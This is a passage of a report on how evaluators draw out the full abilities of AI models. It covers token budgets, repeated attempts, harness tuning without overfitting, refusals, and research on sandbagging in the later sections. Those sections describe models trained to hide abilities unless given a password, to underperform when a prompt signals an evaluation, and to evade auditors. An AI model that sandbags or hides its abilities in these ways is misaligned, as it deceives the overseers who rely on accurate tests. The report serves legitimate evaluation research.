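- **Repeated submissions:** on the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the harness had saved it.

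The table shows the average gain in score when the budget rises from a typical published level to AISI's cap. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
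| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the typical budgets for those benchmarks are already large. AISI's cap for Terminal-Bench was only 37% higher than the typical budget. AISI's blog post starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks at 10 million, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. The post does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. A 25% gain would raise a score of 40% to 65% in the first case and to 50% in the second. Neither reported gain is directly comparable with the figures in the table.

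The FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly improved with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The HealthBench agents had no tools, though the scaffold or the AI grader may also have held the scores down.

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run tests, but much less so for someone asking a question that nobody nearby can answer.

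The scoring was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

### Cyber tasks and simulated networks

AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI reports that about 8% of all its tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

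Success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget B:

s(B) ≈ a + b log₂ B.

Each doubling therefore added about the same number of points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since success cannot exceed 100%.

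AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on two cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain in steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 59% would take it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported. A gain of 59 percentage points would take it to nearly 29 steps, well above the 22 completed in the best single run by any model.

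Six extra steps out of 32 is a modest gain, but a novice without the skill to improve the agent's scaffold can get it just by paying for more tokens.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, up from its earlier estimate of 14. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the increase could easily be chance. AISI also recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts on its second range, a simulated industrial system that no model had previously solved.

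Neither range has active defenders, which matters more with a large budget. Agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, so they can use tens of millions of tokens on failed attempts that might get a real intruder caught. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests probably now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

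AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

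### What large budgets cost

Single runs are fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

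The earlier specification gave the ransom gang 100 million tokens for $500. At the price AISI gives for Opus, $500 would buy nearly 600 million. The specification should therefore set the budget in money and recalculate the token cap for each model. But cheap tokens don't make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

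Most of the expense comes from repetition. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks cost $3,550 for one model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a free tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money on easy and hopeless tasks, leaving more for those where another attempt could change the result.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

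Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts (p = 5%), someone who can make 20 independent attempts (k = 20) has a 64% chance of at least one success.

A short test can easily miss an ability. By the same formula, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in the gang's specification. The tester would need 59 attempts, costing up to $29,500, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

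But the 64% is usable ability only if someone can tell which attempt worked. If a model writes 20 answers to a mathematics question and one is correct, a person who picks at random has a 5% chance of choosing it, no better than with a single answer. Suppose a checker finds a correct answer, when there is one, with probability q. The usable success rate is then

q × [1 − (1 − p)^k].

If q is 50%, the 64% falls to 32%. In the invoicing repair, q is close to 100% because the tests identify a working fix. An intruder can also see whether the agent has reached the file servers. A laboratory procedure is much harder to check, because each candidate may need its own experiment.

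When nobody can check the answers, a common method is voting, which chooses the most frequent one. This works badly when the model rarely succeeds, since the correct answer may appear once while several wrong ones agree. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) compared voting with a method that tests the individual claims in each answer. In several settings, voting stopped improving or fluctuated as the number of answers grew, while checking the claims gave steadier gains.

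Repetition also gives the scorer more chances to accept a bad answer. If it accepts each bad answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in k bad answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. AISI checked the AI grader it used for Humanity's Last Exam and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers, or about 0.05%. At that rate, the chance is 0.5% for ten bad answers and 4.9% for a hundred. A grader that accepted 2% of bad answers would produce at least one false success in 87% of sets of a hundred bad answers.

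### Why real attempts are not independent

Testers can't put an average score into the formula, because some tasks are much harder than others. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 64% of them when given 20 attempts at each. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, its average is also 5%, but it will still solve only 5% of them with 20 attempts at each. Most benchmarks fall between these two cases. A tester therefore has to repeat each task and count how many the model solves at least once.

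Attempts on the same task can also fail for the same reason. If the scaffold cuts off the instructions, it does so in every attempt, and the model may make the same error about how a program works each time.

Outside the test, one attempt can change the odds of the next. A harness usually gives each attempt a fresh sandbox, but a real company that notices a break-in may change the stolen password, which makes an attacker's second attempt much less likely to succeed. But an agent that remembers why it failed may do better next time. It can learn this way from repeated submissions within one run, but not across separate runs.

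### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. The following example uses invented success rates for a single task and a price of $1 per million tokens. In it, we assume attempts are independent and each stops when it succeeds.

| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Attempts that succeed | Average cost per success | Chance of at least one success from 160 million tokens |
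|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | $495 | 28% (16 attempts) |
| 20 million | 10% | $193 | 57% (8 attempts) |
| 40 million | 25% | $143 | 68% (4 attempts) |
| 80 million | 32% | $201 | 54% (2 attempts) |
| 160 million | 34% | $347 | 34% (1 attempt) |

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the cap on each attempt is very low, because hardly any attempt has time to succeed. It falls as the cap is raised, then rises again when most of the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI found the same pattern in its own results and suggests setting the cap where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending.

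In the example, the lowest point is at a cap of 40 million tokens per attempt, which is also the best cap for dividing up the 160 million. But an attacker whose stolen password will work for only one attempt would do best with the highest cap. A ceiling test that stopped at 40 million would put that attacker's success rate at 25%, when the model could reach 34% with a higher cap.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, dividing each benchmark's full budget among ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. The share rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench, and by only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Starting afresh helps with questions that need no tools, but an agent repairing software has to relearn the code on each attempt. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the gains depend on someone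 being able to recognise the right answer.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who splits the budget by default may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

### Reading a curve of success against budget

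A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of runs at the highest cap. For each run, the tester notes how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at budget B is the share of runs that succeeded within B tokens. Plotting the budget on a logarithmic scale helps because every doubling then takes up the same width.

A curve drawn this way can never fall, so it hides cases where a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. It may also understate performance at small budgets, because an agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend more of them exploring before it answers than it would if it had only 5 million. If the result at a small budget matters, as it does when the concern is a novice attacker, the tester should rerun the test with that budget as the cap.

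Most of the information is at the right-hand end. AISI measures the slope there from the last doubling:

slope = [s(cap) − s(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

If the success rate rises from 50% at 25 million tokens to 53% at 50 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI treats a slope below 1 point as nearly flat. This is a strict test, because 1 point per tenfold increase is a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two additional successes during that doubling are enough to exceed it.

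By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million, so even those large caps gave only lower bounds on the models' performance.

A flat curve has several possible causes, and how the failed runs ended helps distinguish them. When models were told whether their answers were correct, 39% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench ended because they ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended because the agent kept submitting much the same answer. More tokens could therefore help on Terminal-Bench, while a better scaffold or a hint is more promising on SWE-Bench Pro. However, the rule that stops repetitive agents may have ended some runs there too early.

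For a ceiling test, the tester can keep doubling the cap until the model solves no new tasks and few failed runs end for lack of tokens. AISI is working on a similar standard, the "minimum informative budget", at which the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. The tester can also stop once the cap reaches what the attacker could afford, but the result then applies only to attackers with that much money. If the tester runs out of money while the score is still rising, the score is a lower bound, and the tester should publish it with the curve of score against cap.

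Extending the curve by eye is risky, especially when the score counts only complete successes. On The Last Ones, the number of full completions would have stayed at zero up to at least 30 million tokens, and a tester who stopped at 20 million would have seen no reason to continue. But the number of steps completed was already rising at those budgets, so a long test should score partial progress as well as the final result.

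## Improving the harness without fitting it to the test

A larger budget does little for an agent whose prompt is cut short or whose tools don't work. To find and fix such faults, an engineer has to run the agent, work out what went wrong, change the harness and run it again. This can raise the score a lot, but some of the gain may come from luck or from fitting the harness to the test tasks.

METR's September 2024 test of o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, is an early example of how much improving the harness can matter. With METR's existing scaffold, the model did far worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Four days of scaffold changes brought it level with the best public model. METR concluded that o1-preview did not exceed that model, but could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities, partly because many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

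### The tuning cycle

METR's guidelines and the AI Security Institute's checklist lead to much the same procedure:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set, which the engineer may study freely, and a held-out set, which nobody uses until the end.
2. Run a simple baseline on the development set. AISI also recommends a pilot study and choosing the type of analysis in advance.
3. Read the failed runs and note why each one failed.
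4. Change one thing to address the most important cause, then run the whole development set again.
5. Keep the change if it helps, record the result either way so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments, and go back to step 3.
6. At the stopping point, freeze the harness and run it once on the held-out set.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five tasks for informal experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks matters more than the share. If a tester has 100 tasks and holds back 25, the final score of a model with a true success rate of 40% will have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A tester with so few tasks may be better off tuning on fewer and holding back more.

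It is also safer to keep related tasks together, in either the development set or the held-out set. METR groups tasks that share a set-up and scoring system into families, such as several exercises in attacking websites. If one task from a family is in the development set and another is in the held-out set, the engineer can learn about the second from the first.

The development set has to resemble the test. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR reports that its general development tasks were a poor guide to its AI research tasks. It had no separate development set for the research tasks, so it did little tuning and chose a scaffold based on initial runs.

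### Which failures to fix

METR sorts failures into three categories, which it calls spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. It described them as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures actually divide this way. In the earlier example of a ransom gang trying to reach a company's file servers, they might look like this:

| What went wrong | Category | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
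| The agent asks for permission to log in and waits for an answer | Spurious | Fixes it wherever it appears, including in the held-out runs |
| The agent checks every machine so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Trade-off | Tries to fix it during development, or treats it as spurious |
| The agent misunderstands how the network controls access | Real | Tries to fix it during development, then counts any that remain as failures |

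A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on nearly every task. A trade-off has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent told to check fewer machines may miss the only way into another network. A real failure has no obvious fix, although a much better scaffold might overcome it.

METR suggests that a failure is likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot it and if it recurs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always gives up too early probably has a bad habit that an instruction could correct, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take probably has a real weakness in planning.

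Repairing spurious failures in the held-out runs is an exception to freezing the harness. METR allows the tester to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option can inflate the score, since an agent that stopped to ask for permission might have failed later. Rerunning the task is better when feasible, and the tester should report the score both with and without the repairs.

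This leaves a lot to the tester's judgment, and a developer that wants a low score could abuse it. METR therefore treats a significantly lower score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. It also recommends that an outside reviewer read the held-out transcripts and check that every failure has an explanation that fits the rules.

### Why the best of ten looks too good

Suppose an engineer tries ten versions of a harness on 50 development tasks. All ten are equally good, with a true success rate of 40%. The standard error of each score is

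√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore appear to score

40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51%.

The engineer's apparent 11-point gain is not a real improvement. The table gives the winner's average score for other numbers of versions and tasks.

| Versions tried | On 50 tasks | On 200 tasks |
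|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 43% |
| 10 | 51% | 45% |
| 100 | 57% | 49% |

In practice the errors are not independent, because versions of a harness running the same model tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If any two equally good versions get different results on a share d of n tasks, the best of ten gains about

1.54 × √(d / 2n).

If errors are independent and the success rate is 40%, d is 48%, which gives the 11 points above. In Liu and Han's coding tests, the median d was 13%. At that rate, the best of ten harness versions tested on 50 tasks would gain about 5.5 points by luck, which is more than many real improvements add.

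On new tasks the winner's average score falls back to 40%, which is why the final measurement needs a held-out set. That set gives an unbiased score only until the tester uses it to choose between versions. Running all ten versions on the held-out tasks and reporting the highest score would bring back the same bias.

A harness can also fit its development tasks in a way that more runs won't reveal. If the engineer adds a hint about where the practice networks keep their passwords, the agent really does get better at those networks. METR treats a development score well above the held-out score as a warning of this, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. It also suggests testing a less tuned version to see whether the tuning made held-out performance worse.

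### Automated harness search

AI models can now run much of this cycle themselves. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with an agent whose only tool was a command line. In each round, the agent attempted all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent read the transcripts and wrote up the causes of success and failure. A third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that had not worked. All three agents used GPT-5.4, and the editing agent could not change the scorer, the model or its reasoning budget.

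Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex, a harness designed by people, scored 71.9%. But Lin and colleagues tuned and scored their harness on the same 89 tasks and kept the version with the highest score. If equally good versions got different results on 13% of tasks, picking the best of ten would add about 3 points to the score by luck, even with two runs per task.

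The harness gained much less on tasks that were not used to tune it. It scored 75.6% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.2% for the original command-line agent. That is a difference of about two tasks, though the harness used 12% fewer tokens.

The tuned harness also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the harness contains general engineering knowledge. The gains do show that it was not fitted only to GPT-5.4. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks, so they could also have benefited from lessons specific to those tasks.

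The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that its changes fixed, but only 11% of those they broke. A human engineer who reruns only the tasks that failed before a change would miss any that it broke, so step 4 of the cycle uses the whole development set.

Together, the changes also raised the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. When Lin and colleagues added the new long-term memory, tools and automatic checks to the original agent one at a time, the score rose by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points. Those gains total 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%, apparently because several components made the agent repeat the same checks. Some of this difference is noise because there were so few tasks, but changes that help separately still need to be tested together.

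In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measured how well such improvements carry over to new tasks. They used the public ARC-AGI-3 games and nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote a harness, played five development games through it, and revised it twice using the results. They then tested every version on 20 games that the model had not used to build or revise the harness.

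The second revision scored 8.42 points higher than the original harness on the development games, but only 2.80 points higher on the held-out games. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain ran from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit. Fifteen harnesses improved and twelve got worse. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since scores from ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

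One of the largest losses came from a change to memory. In a run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model replaced a chain of connected calls with independent calls and limited notes. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. The same kind of saving lowered Sol's score in ARC Prize's standard harness.

The models could have kept an earlier version but never did, and every revision changed at least 84 lines of code. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead selected the version with the best development score, the average held-out gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and only five harnesses were worse than the original. They thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test, but keeping every old version requires almost no extra resources.

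In their results, broad rewrites raised scores slightly more on average than small edits, though the difference could be chance. The reason to change one thing at a time is that the engineer can then tell what caused the result.

Automated search is cheap enough to matter for dangerous-capability tests. Playing the games cost much more, but the coding work for all 27 harnesses cost about $1,350, or $50 each, which even a novice could pay. A ceiling test should therefore include a harness the model has built or revised for itself. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for letting agents improve their own harnesses, since different models need different designs.

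A harness that the model revised itself should not be the only one in the test. Claude Opus 5's own revised harnesses averaged 39.95 on the held-out games at extra-high effort, while a harness developed with human guidance scored 100 on every public game at the same setting. The comparison is uneven because the developers of the human-guided harness used all the public games to choose their design, but a gap of about 60 points suggests that a human engineer could still help considerably.

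### Dividing the effort between models

A comparison can also mislead when engineers have spent more time on one model than another. METR spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models, even though switching it to the Triframe scaffold had improved its results significantly. METR speculated that much more elicitation would not have changed its overall findings, but was not confident of this. Older models have a less visible advantage because engineers developed the usual scaffold while working with them, which may be why o1-preview looked so weak at first.

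Giving every model the same harness does not solve this if the aim is to compare their best performance. For that aim, the International Network allows prompts and settings to differ between models, but not the scoring. A fair comparison gives each model the same development tasks, engineering time and budget for trial runs. Time spent on plain faults, such as errors from a provider's service, should not count towards a model's engineering time.

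The number of versions should also be the same for each model. In the selection example, a model given ten versions on 50 tasks would appear to score 51%, and an equally good model given three would appear to score 46%. Held-out tasks remove this difference in luck, but they don't remove any real advantage from the extra work.

Engineers also learn as they go, so the model they tune last benefits from their work on the others. To correct for this, they can run every model in every finished harness on the development set, pick the best harness for each model, and then run each chosen pair on the held-out tasks. With three models and three harnesses, this takes nine development runs.

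A ceiling test doesn't require equal effort on each model. If one model is close to a danger threshold and another is far below it, most of the effort should go to the first, as long as nobody then uses the scores to rank the two.

### When to stop

Under METR's guidelines, the tester must first deal with every spurious failure on the development set. After that, the work can end when the tester has addressed all the major types of failure, or has addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures in the final runs could take a lot of labour.

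When the concern is a particular attacker, the limit can be based on that attacker's resources, such as the two weeks of engineering in the gang's specification. Either way, the tester should choose the rule before seeing any scores. Otherwise a developer may stop as soon as the result is comfortably below a threshold, or a critic may continue until the result exceeds one.

Sometimes testers stop improving the harness only because they lose access to the model, as happened with o1-preview. They should then list the fixable failures that remain, so readers can allow for gains they had not yet found.

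METR suggests checking the result later by having another team try to improve it significantly. The second engineer in the gang's specification does this on a small scale, but should work only from the practice networks. An engineer who has read the transcripts of the ten failed attempts knows the test network, so a success there would be much weaker evidence about any other company's network. If the engineer needs those transcripts to find the fault, the tester should have another unseen network ready for the final runs.

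## When a better scaffold is not enough

Some failures persist through every change to the scaffold because their cause is in the model. The model may refuse the task, have had too little training with the tools, or hold back an ability it has. Fixing these failures requires changing the model, by removing its safeguards or training it further. For most frontier models, only the developer can make these changes or allow a tester to make them.

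### Refusals and safeguards

Most refusals are easy to find because the model explicitly declines in the transcript. METR also lists less obvious forms: a model may wrongly insist that it cannot use the internet, or do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it. METR counts these as spurious failures because a little more training will probably remove them.

Refusals can determine whether a model appears to cross a danger threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, so it got 38 questions right and refused 16. That is 86% of the 44 questions it answered. If the refused questions were no harder than the others, a version that never refused would have passed the 80% threshold.

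This correction works for short questions, but when an agent refuses halfway through an attack, the later steps go untested, and evaluators can't tell from the transcript how it would have done on them. They therefore ask developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and ask them to turn off any filters that block its output.

They also ask because safeguards can fail. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. The paper adds that people regularly discover new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusals. Someone who steals the model's weights can use either method, and an ordinary customer can use a jailbreak.

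If a tester succeeds with the public version, other customers may be able to do the same today. If the tester fails, the result does not show whether the safeguards, the model's limits or both were responsible. If it was the safeguards, the next jailbreak could make the result obsolete. A tester who uses the public version to check the safeguards therefore also needs the helpful-only version to find out what the model can do without them.

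### Too little practice with the tools

A model with too little tool training attempts the task but keeps making the same clumsy mistakes. It may write commands in a format the harness cannot read, or fetch web pages from the command line when it has a browser. The tester should first check that the tool descriptions are clear. If the mistakes continue, the model probably needs more tool training.

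METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. Developers now do much of this training before release, so a better scaffold is most likely to fall short with tools that a model has rarely used, such as specialised biology software.

### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, either on purpose or because of its training. A developer might train a model to sandbag in order to fool an auditor, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Training meant to erase dangerous knowledge can also cause sandbagging by accident if it only hides that knowledge. A model with its own aims might sandbag to avoid restrictions.

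It is hard to test a method for finding hidden abilities without knowing what is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities themselves. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password reveals the true ability, so the share that a method recovers without it is

R = (s_elicited − s_locked) / (s_password − s_locked).

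The tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains so little information.

The quality of the examples mattered too. With examples from a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the tested model's true ability, no matter how many examples there were. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because a model may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

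Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the tester only has to judge the answers. In one version, they sampled 640 answers from the model in each round and trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a right answer. A model that is right one time in ten gives about 64 correct answers per round, but if it is right only one time in a thousand, about half of the rounds contain no correct answer to reinforce.

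In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with methods that take fewer resources. To make some models harder to unlock, they used circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting with solved examples or the opening words of the model's answer recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, did not work even on the multiple-choice questions.

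### A follow-up without fine-tuning

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, partly overturned that last result. A model's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. They found the direction v in which this state differs most clearly between honest and sandbagged answers, then set the state's position along v to its honest value, t:

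h′ = h − (h·v)v + t v.

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest one was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from the locked value to the honest one, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Moving the position to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden ability. This may be why steering had failed, since a push that stops short of the threshold does almost nothing.

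The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral, but only 44% for Gemma. It also worked on three programming models, though Le and colleagues built these themselves, and the locks may have been easier to undo. It failed on circuit-broken models.

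Le and colleagues found the direction v by comparing the model's internal states with and without the password, which a real tester would not have. The tester would need another situation in which the model answers honestly. It could involve a harmless subject, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the direction depended on how the model had been made to sandbag.

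The method also requires access to the model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can already fine-tune the model. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still described fine-tuning as the most widely used approach.

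### Looking for sandbaggers blind

The people running these experiments knew which models were hiding something, but the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The auditors, a second team, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two right, still fewer than guessing would have on average.

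The transcripts were often misleading. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its work. An automated reader reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in an honest model, partly because of arithmetic errors such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9. Another honest model looked suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed. In an easier practice round, the team caught a sandbagger whose errors were obviously deliberate. A transcript can therefore expose clumsy sandbagging, but one without obvious signs is weak evidence that the model did its best.

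Fine-tuning on one correct example recovered all the ability that both sandbaggers were hiding on the task in question. The team ran out of time during the game to try this on the hacking challenges where the second sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. In a test after the game, fine-tuning raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had also improved Oak beyond the ability it was hiding.

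Some honest models also improved, by 10 points on one test, so the team could not reliably tell them apart from sandbaggers. That matters for detecting whether a model or its developer is being deceptive, but much less for a ceiling test, which needs only the higher score.

A model can also learn a trick from a single example. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. The final measurement therefore needs tasks that the model can't solve by copying its training examples.

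Training on examples from other tests did not recover the ability of Oak, which sandbagged only on the hacking challenges. Training the models not to refuse also failed to recover either sandbagger's ability, although Hofstätter and colleagues had succeeded with this method. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the test. Their result means that a helpful-only version of a model can still sandbag, so testers need fine-tuning access as well.

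### Would this work on a model with its own aims?

All of these models sandbagged because researchers had trained them to. A lock trained into a model this way is close to a reflex, and may be easier to undo than a strategy the model has worked out for itself. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, the difficulty also depended on timing, and models that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

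A model with its own reasons for sandbagging might recognise that it was in training, perform well there, and underperform again elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that the tester had no good answers to reward. The model would then be deliberately causing the one-in-a-thousand problem from the mathematics tests.

On the other hand, such a model might have to work out in writing when and how to underperform, and a tester could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think the models of 2025 probably could not have reliably hidden sandbagging without special training, but the researchers could not give strong assurances of this.

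Le and colleagues came slightly closer to the natural case, although they still chose which behaviour to reward. They used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The trained model scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with cues worded in ways it had not seen before. Their method recovered 99% of the difference.

These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can undo a lock a developer installed, reasonable evidence about abilities hidden by accident, and weak evidence about a model that is actively resisting. They also mostly cover short tasks with clear answers. For open-ended research, there may be nobody who can write a good example, and examples from another model could disrupt the way a reasoning model thinks.

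### What companies do

Companies rarely report fine-tuning of this kind. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic used it in its 2024 tests of Claude 3, with examples from an earlier Claude, but the researchers' own results suggest that such examples could have left some ability hidden. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) that by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only versions of their models, but neither had reported fine-tuning for a particular dangerous task.

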